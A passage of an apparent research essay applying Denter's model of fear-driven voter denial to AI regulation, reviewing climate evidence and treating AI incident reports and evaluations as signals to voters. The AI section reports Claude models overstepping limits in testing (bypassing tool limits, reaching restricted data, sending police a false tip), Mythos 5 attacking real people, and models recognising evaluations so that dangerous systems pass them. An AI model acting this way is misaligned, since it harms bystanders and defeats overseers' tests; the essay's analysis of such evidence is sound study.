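The same thing happens with other signals. When both candidates are honest, the one further from the voters' initial expectation wins, because two pieces of evidence justify a bigger change of mind than one. Each candidate can therefore gain by going further than their own evidence warrants. Kartik and colleagues find that competition leaves voters no better off than if a single unbiased politician were certain to win, and worse off if both candidates have a chance of winning.

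On this account, a candidate with alarming private information about AI would promise stricter rules than they thought best. But this result requires a wide range of possible policies. Kartik and colleagues contrast it with a 2003 model by Heidhues and Lagerlöf, which has only two policies and gives candidates a reason to pander to what voters already believe. Informed candidates can therefore neglect a severe danger even when no voter is in denial.

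The number of policies could also matter in Denter's model. He assumes that losses grow in proportion to the distance from the right policy, so a voter always prefers one extreme or the other, and allowing compromises would change nothing. If losses grew with the square of the distance instead, a voter who ignored bad news and stayed at 20% would want a policy about 43% of the way from the mild one to the strict one. Most voters are like this in the severe state, so both candidates would offer that compromise. In the mild state, most voters have accepted good news, so both candidates would offer the mild policy.

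This variation isn't in the paper, but it seems relevant to AI, where legislators can choose among many rules between requiring the publication of test results and banning a product. Denial would then produce half-measures, and in the example the loss in the severe state would be about 3, compared with 5 under the mild policy and 2 under the strict one.

*Confirmation bias and signaling in Downsian elections* (Millner, Ollivier and Simon, 2017) adds biased voters to a version of Kartik, Squintani and Tinn's model. These voters give too little weight to information that conflicts with their initial expectations. Platforms therefore change voters' beliefs less, so candidates gain less by exaggerating, and a moderate bias can leave voters better off. Every observer in the model, biased or not, would prefer the typical voter to be more biased than the observer.

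Some denial of danger could be useful in the same way if candidates were overstating the danger. But confirmation bias differs from fear, because a worried voter with confirmation bias doubts reassuring news, whereas Denter's voters accept it eagerly however worried they were at first. Confirmation bias and fear would be hard to tell apart in an electorate that starts out unworried, because people discount bad news in both cases.

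### Voters who want different things

In Denter's model, all voters gain or lose equally from regulation. In Le Yaouanq's, some voters like regulation more than others regardless of the danger, and each can suppress a public warning, though doing so lowers their utility by a fixed amount. The people most opposed to regulation are the most likely to suppress the warning, but denial can also spread among moderates, much as Bénabou and Tirole describe. If there are enough moderates, the same electorate may end up either accepting the warning or denying it.

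The 2018 draft has no competing parties. The published version, *A model of voting with motivated beliefs* (2023), adds two, and their platforms don't have to converge. In one equilibrium, each party appeals to a group of voters with a different degree of denial. For AI, this could mean that one party campaigns on the danger while the other dismisses it.

Little, Schnakenberg and Turner (2021), in *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability*, separate two effects of motivated reasoning in a model where voters judge an incumbent. Voters with different preferences form different beliefs, and voters in general respond less to the incumbent's performance. The second effect usually causes most of the harm to accountability. It is also closer to Denter's model, where someone who has just received alarming news believes the same as someone who has received none.

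Little and colleagues also show that their model is equivalent to standard models in which voters are Bayesian but have different preferences or information. It would therefore be hard to tell from election results alone whether voters are in denial. Researchers would need to measure beliefs, preferably before and after people receive the same evidence.

### Inaction without denial

*Informational Spillovers and Climate Policy Appropriateness* (Melnick, 2026) explains weak climate policy in a model where voters are fully Bayesian. In each of two countries, a politician has imperfect private information about the danger and chooses whether to act. Voters then judge whether the policy was appropriate, using the other country's policy and messages from an industry group.

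The industry group decides in advance how often to suppress evidence of a severe danger, and voters know this rate. Suppose voters initially put the probability of severe danger at 20%. If the group suppresses the evidence half the time, a reassuring message lowers their estimate to 11%. If it always suppresses the evidence, they learn nothing from the message and stay at 20%. But the group doesn't need to persuade them, because voters who already think the danger is probably small would see strict rules as an overreaction, and politicians who expect to lose office for overreacting do nothing.

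When voters are more worried, the group does better by being honest. Its reports then help voters punish politicians whose policies go further than the danger warrants. Melnick offers this as an explanation for why some companies that used to cast doubt on climate change now acknowledge it.

Melnick's voters and Denter's should react differently to strict laws abroad. When the industry's messages are uninformative, Melnick's voters treat foreign laws as evidence that the danger is serious. If Denter's voters took such laws as bad news, they would ignore them. Using Eurobarometer opinion surveys, Melnick finds that climate laws abroad affect how serious Europeans think climate change is, most strongly when industry messages are uninformative. The evidence is descriptive, but it is hard to reconcile with voters who ignore all bad news.

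### After the election

Denter's model ends after a single election. In reality, the harm may arrive before the next one, and voters may reward a candidate who warned them. Political scientists call voting based on past performance "retrospective voting."

The reward for having warned voters would have to be quite strong to change the candidates' behavior. Suppose a candidate warns of the harm by offering the strict policy and loses for certain. If harm occurs before the next election, which has probability *h*, this candidate is certain to win that election. Otherwise it is an even contest. The candidate can therefore expect (1 + *h*)/2 wins over the two elections, compared with one from offering the mild policy both times. The warning breaks even only if harm is certain to occur before the next election. If voters remembered the warning for five later elections, it would increase the candidate's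 expected wins once *h* was above 20%. Parties might plan that far ahead, but few individual candidates would.

Parties may also learn little from repeated elections. In *Biased learning from elections*, Little, Mack and Pepinsky model a party that wants to believe voters agree with it. The party chooses more extreme platforms, which makes its rival more extreme too, and it can blame poor results on unfair elections. A party could therefore keep offering a strict platform despite repeated losses, whereas Denter's candidates know exactly how voters will react and never offer a platform sure to lose.

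An incumbent who wasn't bound by a campaign promise could act before the next election and hope voters give credit for it. The evidence from natural disasters is discouraging. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US disaster spending with presidential election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, even though each dollar of preparedness prevented an estimated $15 or so of later damage.

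Denial could explain this pattern, because people have no reason to avoid believing in a flood that has already happened. But the pattern could also arise because voters see relief money arrive and see little when preparation prevents a disaster. They may also be unable to tell a sensible precaution from an overreaction, as in Melnick's model.

Later theory has questioned whether voters' mistakes about disasters necessarily leave them worse off. Millner and colleagues describe a 2014 model by Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita in which voters let events outside politicians' control, such as natural disasters, affect their votes. Politicians may respond with more moderate policies, and voters can end up better off than if they had judged more carefully. But the model doesn't overturn the finding that American voters fail to reward disaster preparedness, despite their long experience of hurricanes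 and floods. Voters would have much less experience to draw on when deciding whether to reward precautions against severe harm from AI.

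## Climate evidence: do people discard frightening news?

In Denter's model, candidates neglect a severe danger because voters who get bad news don't change their beliefs. Several experiments and surveys, some about climate change, test parts of this claim about voters. A complete test would give people frightening evidence about the climate, vary how much they had to fear from climate change, and measure what they then believed. The studies so far fall short of that in different ways.

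### A $20 reason to deny climate change

In *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) gave some participants a motive to doubt climate science and tested whether they did. The 4,000 participants matched the US adult population in age, sex, income, region and education.

About 800 participants could either let a $20 donation go to an organisation that fights climate change or keep the money. Another 800 or so could only divide the $20 between two such organisations. Both groups then had to guess, without advance warning, how many out of 100 climate scientists doubt that human activity is the main cause of recent warming. A good guess could earn up to $4. People who have just taken money from a climate charity can feel better about it if they think the science is shaky, so Stoetzer and Zimmermann expected the first group to give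 higher numbers.

The first group's average was slightly lower, at 33.3 scientists compared with 35.6. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 5.3 lower to 0.8 higher, so any increase in doubt was probably less than one scientist in 100. Among people who had no chance to keep the money, Republicans' average guess was 13 higher than Democrats'.

Two other comparisons gave the same result. Participants chose between an accurate video about climate change and one that played it down. Of those who could keep the money, 49.7% picked the slanted video, compared with 51.5% of those who couldn't. Another group heard about the videos before deciding whether to keep the $20, so they knew an excuse would be available. About 44% of them kept it, compared with 41% of people who heard about the videos afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

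The averages may hide differences between participants, because only the 41% or so who kept the money needed an excuse. If nobody else's beliefs changed, an average increase of 0.8 would mean an increase of about 2 among those who kept it, which is still small. But people who gave up $20 may have wanted to believe the cause deserved it. In an exploratory analysis, Stoetzer and Zimmermann found that the median guess was 5 lower in the group that could keep the money. Some participants may therefore have exaggerated the scientific consensus while others played it down.

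The bigger problem with using this result to judge Denter's model is that the experiment varied guilt but not fear. Both groups had the same reasons to fear a warmer planet, so any denial caused by fear would be equally common in both, and comparing them would not reveal it. The question was also about the cause of warming, and believing that the cause is natural does little to comfort a frightened person. The experiment is good evidence against motivated beliefs that excuse selfish behavior, but it provides little evidence about the fear-driven beliefs in Denter's model.

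Participants in both groups thought about a third of climate scientists doubted a conclusion that nearly all climate scientists accept. Stoetzer and Zimmermann suggest two interpretations. Motivated reasoning may matter little here, and straightforward information campaigns could correct the mistake. Or people on the political right may deny climate change because denial is part of their political identity, in which case information would do much less.

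### Distrust can look like denial

It is also possible that hardly anyone is deceiving themselves. In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019), James Druckman and Mary McGrath review the research and argue that the findings could be explained equally well by people wanting accurate beliefs but disagreeing about which sources are credible.

Suppose a voter gives severe harm a probability of 20% and thinks climate scientists are alarmists who would issue an alarming report 98% of the time if the danger were severe and 80% of the time if it were mild. An alarming report then raises the voter's belief only to 23%, still below the 25% threshold from the earlier example. A reassuring report lowers it to about 2%, because alarmists would hardly ever issue one if the danger were severe. Much like the voters in Denter's model, this voter nearly ignores bad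 news and accepts good news almost fully, but does so while following Bayes' rule exactly. The uneven response comes from the voter's view of scientists, which may be quite wrong, rather than from fear.

Sunstein, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues (2016), in *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change*, found that people who doubted man-made climate change and did not favor an international agreement on emissions discarded frightening news. These people changed their beliefs when told that temperatures would probably rise less than previously thought, but not when told that they would rise more. Strong believers in man-made climate change responded more to the bad news than to the good news.

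If fear of warming were the main influence, both groups should have preferred the good news. In Denter's model, voters can prefer bad news, but only if the unavoidable loss is small and they are nearly certain that the strict policy is coming, which seems unlikely for most people worried about the climate. Confirmation bias or different views about whom to trust would explain both patterns more simply. Engelmann and colleagues also point out that studies of how people judge their own future risks found similar results, which critics have explained as ordinary Bayesian updating.

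To tell fear from distrust, researchers would need to change how much people have to fear while keeping the evidence and its source the same. For example, they could use a lottery to give full flood insurance to half the households in a town on a flood plain. They would then show everyone the same forecast from the same agency and pay for accurate estimates of the risk. Households would learn nothing about the flood risk from the lottery, and the two groups should trust the agency equally on average. If the uninsured households gave lower estimates than the insured ones, fear would be the most likely reason.

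Before people read the forecast, the researchers should also ask them how much they trust the agency. Someone in denial may decide that a source is unreliable only after hearing its report, as voters do in Denter's version with fake news, so distrust that appears only after bad news would be a symptom of denial.

### Fear in the laboratory

The experiments by Engelmann and colleagues already have this structure, with electric shocks and lost money in place of floods. Participants had to say which of two types of pattern they had seen. The type that signaled a possible shock or loss changed between rounds, so the same pattern was sometimes threatening and sometimes harmless. Participants' answers had no effect on whether the harm occurred, much as one voter's opinion has no effect on the climate.

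| Experiment | Participants | What was at stake | Accuracy lost on the unwelcome pattern (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Losing money | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Losing money | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Losing money | 8.5 |
| 5, first half | 300 | Losing money | about 14 |
| 5, second half | 300 | Failing to gain money | about −5 |

Across the first four experiments, people correctly identified 78.1% of harmless patterns and 69.8% of threatening ones. Guessing would get 50% right, so the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over guessing. Both halves of the fifth experiment put the same amount of money at stake, but people who started with nothing and hoped to gain it were slightly pessimistic. This suggests that wishful thinking depends partly on whether people see an outcome as a loss.

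These results don't fully match any version of Denter's model. In the version where self-deception takes a fixed effort, people should deny more when they have more to lose. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made participants more anxious, but it increased wishful thinking by only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. In the basic model, voters can ignore even overwhelming evidence, but participants were much less able to ignore evidence when the pattern was clear. When the task was to judge whether a screen had more red or blue dots, participants who always counted the dots were right 88% of the time and showed no statistically significant wishful thinking.

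Engelmann and colleagues propose that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit but not beyond it, and that clearer evidence lowers the limit. If voters are like this, making the harm sound worse may not increase denial much, and they should accept very clear evidence.

The distortion may also be too small to change many votes. In the first experiment, participants gave an average probability of 48.6% to having seen the shock pattern, 1.4 points below the true figure of 50%. In the earlier example with a smoothly rising cost of self-deception, the median voter in the severe state had to lower their belief from 29% to 25% for the mild policy to win, so a 1.4-point shift would not be enough. However, the loss of accuracy was four times as large in the second experiment, and Engelmann and colleagues warn that their effect sizes are unlikely to predict those in any particular real situation.

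Climate change is a different threat from a shock that may come within eight seconds. In *Making the future too bright* (2024), a University of Amsterdam press release, the researchers give climate change as an example of people becoming too hopeful when things are uncertain. That may be right, but none of their five experiments was about the climate.

### Dread in everyday life

Survey evidence shows more directly that people suffer now from expecting a bad future. *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences* (Dawson and Johnson, 2026) uses 17 years of data on 13,969 people in Britain. Each year, the survey asked whether people expected to be better or worse off financially in a year's time, and measured their psychological well-being on a 36-point scale.

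In years when people expected to be worse off, their well-being was 0.58 points lower than when they expected no change. When they expected to be better off, it was only 0.09 points higher. Dread had about six times the effect of pleasant anticipation, but that ratio is imprecise because the second number is close to zero. The confidence interval for pleasant anticipation alone is consistent with ratios from about 4 to 22. Actually becoming worse off lowered well-being by 1.06 points, so expecting a loss lowered well-being a little over half as much as experiencing one.

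This supports Denter's assumption that bad expectations are painful, although low well-being could also lead people to expect worse finances. It does not show that people change their beliefs to escape the pain. The people who reported lower well-being were those who expected to be worse off, so they at least had not persuaded themselves otherwise.

Dread doesn't always make people avoid information. Dawson and Johnson find that people with stronger dread are more impatient, and argue that these people want to get the uncertainty over with. In a University of Bath summary of the research, Dawson suggests that people may avoid medical screening if the results take a long time to arrive. If waiting puts people off, climate change should be especially easy to avoid thinking about, since nobody will get a final result for decades.

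### Denter's own data

Denter tests the prediction about trust by comparing 19 democracies. The analysis measures climate performance with the Climate Change Performance Index, which runs from 0 to 100, and trust as the percentage of people who have confidence in their national government. Across four versions of the analysis, the coefficient is between 0.48 and 0.52, so a country with 10 points more trust scores about 5 points higher on climate performance.

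This estimate is very uncertain because it uses only 19 countries. In the simplest version, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.95, or from almost no relationship to one twice as strong as the estimate. In the version that adds only a measure of climate risk, the estimate is significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. Denter also controls for oil reserves, but Canada has about 90% of the oil in the sample, so this control mostly separates Canada from the other 18 countries.

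The measures don't match the model very well. Only a fifth of the index measures general climate policy, and the rest measures emissions, renewable energy and energy use, which also depend on geography and industry. Voters may also have confidence in a government without expecting it to choose the right climate policy, for example because it promises to leave their cars and heating alone. And since the data don't include beliefs about the climate, they can't show whether trusting voters accept bad news more readily.

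Denter's second piece of evidence is the Pew series on how many Americans care a great deal about climate change. Its timing is a problem, even apart from the pandemic and inflation. The 2023 figure of 37% is almost the same as the 36% from 2016, before alarming language became more common. The high figure in 2018 may be what needs explaining.

People may also have become more or less willing to admit that they don't care. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2021), in *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism*, used list experiments to look for hidden doubts about climate change in Germany and the United States. In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. One group's list includes an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the groups' average counts shows how many people agree with it. If ordinary surveys miss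 some scepticism, part of a fall in reported concern could come from people answering more frankly.

The two pieces of evidence are also hard to combine. In the basic model, trust matters only if the unavoidable loss Δ is no greater than 1, but the argument about language is that it persuaded Americans that Δ was above 1. Both could be true if Americans expected a larger unavoidable loss than voters in most of the other countries did, but neither dataset measures this.

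### Trust and paying for prevention

Trust can affect support for prevention even when nobody denies the danger. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes a laboratory experiment by the political scientist Talbot Andrews and colleagues. Thirty students, in groups of five, played citizens and leaders who had to use real money to prevent simulated disasters. The leaders knew the cost of prevention and could exaggerate it to the citizens. When leaders could profit from overpayment, citizens trusted them less and contributed less.

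The citizens had good reason to suspect that they were being overcharged, whatever they thought of the disaster. Denter's model leaves out this reason for distrust, because everyone in it knows the cost and politicians can't keep the money for themselves. The sample of thirty students is small, though the result is expected. Andrews suggests committing funds to specific projects in advance, or returning carbon tax revenue to the public, so that voters have less reason to worry about where the money goes.

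Andrews also thinks that people who worry about climate change but don't know what to do about it "tune out" because thinking about it is stressful. This explanation is much closer to Denter's view, but the experiment did not test it.

Evidence from elections fits the model a little better. *Climate Change and Public Trust in Europe* (Ntounias 2026) summarises research by Ntounias, Lisa Dellmuth, Evelina Jonsson and Christina Schneider on how European regions vote after climate disasters. Disasters increase demand for environmental policy where people trust political institutions, and green parties may make modest gains there. Where trust is low, populist and anti-system parties gain instead.

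In Denter's terms, trusting voters could accept the bad news because they expect the government to act on it. But voters in low-trust regions might accept it just as fully and be angry that the government failed to protect them. Votes alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Surveys of the same people before and after a disaster could, if they separately measured how likely people thought further disasters were and whom they blamed.

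### How much denial to assume

The laboratory results give good support to the assumption that fear makes some people too optimistic when the evidence is unclear. In the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, most participants showed some wishful thinking, but some were consistently too pessimistic. The climate research does not justify assuming that nearly all voters ignore bad news, or that those who do are mainly protecting their peace of mind.

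Denter's result can hold with far fewer voters in denial, but the number needed depends on how clear the evidence is. If the evidence would lead 58% of a Bayesian electorate to vote for the strict policy in the severe state, the policy loses its majority when about one voter in seven ignores all bad news. If clearer evidence would raise that share to 80%, nearly four in ten voters would have to ignore all bad news for the policy to lose its majority.

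Voters who dismiss a warning because they distrust its source have the same effect on the result as voters who dismiss it because it frightens them. Candidates who only want to win can ignore the difference, but it matters to anyone trying to change these voters' minds. Distrustful voters might listen to the same warning from someone they trust, while frightened voters would probably find it just as frightening.

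## AI incident reports and evaluations as signals to voters

In Denter's model, each voter gets a separate signal about the climate, from the news or from direct experience. Few voters have direct experience of the AI dangers that strict rules are meant to prevent, so they depend on incident reports, which are accounts of harm or dangerous behavior by an AI system, and on evaluations, which are tests of what a system can do or tends to do. Companies and government institutes produce most of this evidence and decide what to publish and when. Two disclosures from late 2026 illustrate this.

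### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes actions that the company's Claude models should not have taken during tests and internal work. The models ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached restricted data, and got around limits on their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

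In one case, a model that was supposed to make up tasks on random web pages and carry them out landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented witness account. The police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). If these dates are right, the company took 72 days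 to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police.

Anthropic also chose which examples to describe. It left out the names of the organisations involved and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The police department identified itself, as Stan (2026) notes in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, so the public could compare two accounts of the false tip, but mostly had to rely on the company's account of the other cases.

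A month without reported incidents may mean that nothing happened or that nobody has looked closely enough. The false tip was in Anthropic's test logs for more than two months before anyone there noticed it. Incidents would be even harder to find if models hid them, although Anthropic found in a September assessment of more serious incidents that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions.

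News outlets then emphasized very different things in the October report. The headline of Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, is far more alarming than the company's own assessment. The Pittsburgh television station WPXI ran the AP's account as *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Radio stations in Cape Cod and Sacramento published the same summary, tagged as AI-assisted, under the headline *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026). Someone who saw all these headlines would have been reading about a single disclosure.

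### A model that wonders whether it is being tested

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within a British government department, tests AI models before their release. On December 2 it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a summary of its recent results. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

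*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's new model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This could make good results less reassuring, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. But a model may consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and even if it does conclude that, it may not behave differently.

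Anthropic's own tests come closer to measuring the last of these. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) discusses an audit in which the company looked for signs inside the model that it was treating a situation as a test. In 43% of the transcripts, the reviewers linked this awareness to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

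UK AISI does not sell the models it tests, so voters may find it easier to believe than a company. But during one of its own tests in July, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. The institute's researchers published an investigation of the incident in October.

In Denter's model, every signal arrives before the vote. Anthropic's October report came out 25 days before the US midterm elections, but UK AISI's December findings came out 29 days after them.

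### Which incident reports the public can see

Neither disclosure was an incident report filed under a reporting law and later made public. Such reports are mostly confidential. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The public is due to get a yearly summary of anonymized, combined information starting in 2027. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which must protect confidential information.

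The false tip probably would not have counted as a critical safety incident in California anyway, because the definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Stan reports that after the October disclosures, White House officials said AI companies must notify affected parties of security incidents. Such notice would have reached the Philadelphia police sooner, but not necessarily voters.

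The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs one of the public catalogues of AI incidents. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers some of Anthropic's earlier incidents. The entry is an AI-generated summary of events that were already public, so it makes them easier to find but doesn't add a new signal.

Confidential reporting partly fits Denter's assumption that candidates know more than voters. California officials may pass incident reports on to the governor and the legislature, and Anthropic briefed the White House before publishing its October report. But this favors incumbents, whereas both candidates in the model are equally well informed.

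### When everyone reads the same report

The following calculations change Denter's model to suit this kind of evidence. They aren't in the paper, and all the probabilities are illustrative.

Denter contrasts the separate signals in his model with the single public signal in a 2004 model by Laslier and van der Straeten. AI disclosures are closer to a single public signal. Suppose again that β = 3 and *q* = 20%. Voters start with odds of 1 to 4 that the danger is severe, and the strict policy becomes worthwhile at odds of 1 to 3. To make it worthwhile, an alarming report must raise the odds by at least a third, so it must be at least 1.33 times as likely to appear in the severe state as in the mild one.

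The October report might not raise a voter's belief in severe harm past the threshold, because companies testing unreliable new software on the open internet would probably have embarrassing incidents even if AI posed no severe danger. Suppose a voter thinks such a report had a 90% chance of appearing in the severe state and a 70% chance in the mild one. The report is then 1.29 times as likely in the severe state, and the voter's belief should rise only to 24%, just below the threshold. If the chance in the mild state is 60%, the belief should rise to 27%, just above it. Two Bayesian voters who read the same report could therefore vote differently because they disagree slightly about how likely it was in the mild state.

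Voters who all see the same report also make the same mistakes. The stronger signal in the first example is an alarming report that appears 60% of the time when the danger is severe and 20% of the time when it is mild. If all voters share this signal, the whole electorate is wrong 40% of the time when the danger is severe and 20% of the time when it is mild.

The table shows the average loss from choosing the wrong policy, leaving out the unavoidable loss.

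| | Independent signals | One shared report |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian voters | about 0 | 0.4 |
| Voters who ignore all bad news | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When voters share the same evidence, the total loss under denial is just as large, but denial adds much less to it because even unbiased voters would often be misled. If doing nothing after a worrying AI report turns out to be a mistake, the report may have been too weak to justify doing more.

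The mild-policy equilibrium still exists after the change. When Δ is 2, every voter who sees an alarming report ignores it, and both candidates offer the mild policy. But the equilibrium that was efficient before the change no longer is. If Δ is small and voters trust the government, they believe the report whether or not it is correct, so the candidates have to follow it. Even candidates who know that an alarm is false offer the strict policy, because all the voters have seen the alarm.

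Real voters don't all follow the news, so the strict policy wins only if a majority of them both hear an alarm and accept it. If 70% of voters hear a strong alarm and 30% of those discard it, the strict policy loses because only 49% of the electorate votes for it.

Repetition could instead make voters overestimate the risk of severe harm. A voter who counts the weaker report above twice, once from a newspaper and once from the radio, will reach a belief of 29% when the evidence warrants only 24%. The strict policy could then win because voters mistook a repeated report for independent confirmation. But a voter who wants to feel better can pick the most reassuring account and treat the rest as hype. Experiments by Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people do this more easily when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is when one outlet treats a disclosure as a break-in and the disclosure's author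 treats it as minor.

Voters should also consider what a company would choose to publish. Suppose a serious incident is 90% likely in the severe state and 30% likely in the mild one. If the company always publishes, a report should raise a voter's probability of the severe state from 20% to 43%, and silence should lower it to 3%. If the company hides half the incidents in the severe state, perhaps because they are worse, a report should raise the probability only to 27%, and silence should lower it only to 16%. If it hides two thirds of them, reports are equally likely in both states and should not change the voter's estimate.

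The industry group in Melnick's model suppresses evidence in a similar way, but voters in the model know how often it does so, while real voters have to guess. Someone who wants to believe in the mild state can assume that companies are publishing everything when there is no news and exaggerating when there is.

### Candidates who are unsure as well

Denter's candidates know the true state, but nobody is in that position with AI. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the company's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Both organizations have far better access to the evidence than a typical member of Congress. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators are under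 pressure from the pace of development and the cost of computing power, and that the models' abilities are getting harder to measure.

This makes no difference to a candidate who cares only about winning, because such a candidate needs to know only what voters believe. But it does change how to judge the result. In Denter's model, both candidates offer a policy they know to be wrong. If they instead think severe harm has a 20% probability, the mild policy is also the one they would choose for the country.

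Uncertainty matters more for candidates who care about the danger. In the earlier example, switching to the mild policy when the rival has promised the strict one is worth an extra V/2 to such a candidate, where V is the value of office. If *r* is the probability the candidate gives to severe harm, the switch costs β if the danger is severe and saves 1 if it is mild, so matching the rival is at least as good when

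*r*β − (1 − *r*) ≥ V/2

With β = 3, a candidate who is certain of severe harm keeps the strict promise as long as office is worth no more than 6, as before. If the candidate thinks severe harm is 50% likely, the limit falls to 2. At 25%, it is zero, so any desire for office makes the candidate switch. A deal between the parties to support strict AI rules would therefore be much harder to maintain while the evidence remained disputed, even if politicians on both sides cared about the outcome.

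Uncertainty also makes it easier for candidates to deceive themselves. A politician who has read conflicting reports can decide that the more reassuring one is correct, and then campaign on the popular policy without the discomfort of knowing that the danger is severe and the policy is wrong. Denter's model leaves out this self-deception because its candidates receive evidence that can't be doubted.

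Denter assumes that voters learn nothing about the danger when a candidate unexpectedly offers the strict policy. This is easier to accept if the candidate has read only the reports that everyone else has read, because voters then have little to learn from the candidate's choice. They could learn more from a candidate who had seen confidential incident reports, provided that they knew this and did not suspect the candidate of exaggerating.

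### What a clean test is worth

Evaluations can produce good news as well as bad, and evaluation awareness matters most when the news is good. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, and that dangerous systems pass a safety test 60% of the time and safe ones 80% of the time. Then 120 dangerous systems and 640 safe ones pass. Since 120 of the 760 passing systems are dangerous, a pass should lower a voter's belief that a system is dangerous from 20% to about 16%.

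A test could become this weak because dangerous systems recognise it. For example, they might pass only 20% of the time when they don't realise they are being tested, but always pass when they do. Safe systems would still pass 80% of the time.

| Tests that dangerous systems recognise | Dangerous systems that pass | Belief in severe harm after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 6% |
| Half | 60% | 16% |
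| All | 100% | 24% |

In the last row, passing the evaluation slightly raises the probability that a system is dangerous. Only safe systems ever fail, because they sometimes make mistakes and never adjust their behavior to pass a test.

A motivated voter in Denter's basic model treats any of these passes as proof of safety and lowers their belief to zero. (If self-deception takes more effort the further it goes, the voter would stop somewhere above zero.) At first this changes nothing, since both zero and the Bayesian voter's 16% are below the 25% threshold. But a later report that is 1.8 times as likely in the severe state would bring the Bayesian voter up to the threshold, while no report can move the motivated voter, who is already certain of safety.

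The mistake has an immediate effect if voters start out worried. After a single clean test, a Bayesian voter who began at 35% should still be at 29% and will keep supporting the strict policy, while a motivated voter will stop supporting it.

Running more tests may tell voters little more. Three passes on independent tests with the original pass rates should lower a voter's belief from 20% to about 10%. If the same dangerous systems recognise all three tests, the second and third passes add little information, for the same reason that repeated news stories add little.

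A failed test is more informative. With the original pass rates, dangerous systems fail 40% of the time and safe ones 20%, so a failure should raise the voter's belief that the system is dangerous to 33%, enough to justify the strict policy. Someone who wants to dismiss the failure could argue that the model treated the situation as a simulation in which no real person would be hurt.

The investigation of UK AISI's July incident gives some reason to reject this excuse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model in simulated versions of the original test. It often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a simulation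 as important evidence, even if the model seems to have thought nothing was real.

Evaluation awareness is therefore a better reason to doubt a pass than to doubt a failure, but a voter motivated to avoid believing in severe harm would use it to doubt failures more than passes.

### Harm that rules can and cannot prevent

How voters respond to AI incident reports and evaluations also depends on whether they think regulation would work. Much of the loss that regulation can't prevent may come from abroad, because a country can forbid its own companies to release a dangerous system but can't legislate for foreign developers.

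Suppose a severe danger would cause a total loss of H under the mild policy. Strict domestic rules would prevent this loss unless foreign developers caused the same disaster, which has probability *f*. The unavoidable loss is then Δ = *f*H, and the avoidable loss is β = (1 − *f*)H. The original example, with Δ = 2 and β = 3, has H = 5 and *f* = 0.4. The table varies H and *f*.

| Total loss (H) | Chance of the disaster anyway (*f*) | Δ | β | Belief needed for the strict policy |
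|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.5 | 4.5 | 18% |
| 5 | 40% | 2 | 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 80% | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 10% | 5 | 45 | 2% |
| 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 95% | 47.5 | 2.5 | 29% |

The first row matches the earlier example, in which 4.5 of the total loss of 5 was avoidable. An efficient equilibrium is possible in this case, and even voters who ignore bad news and keep their belief at 20% support the strict policy.

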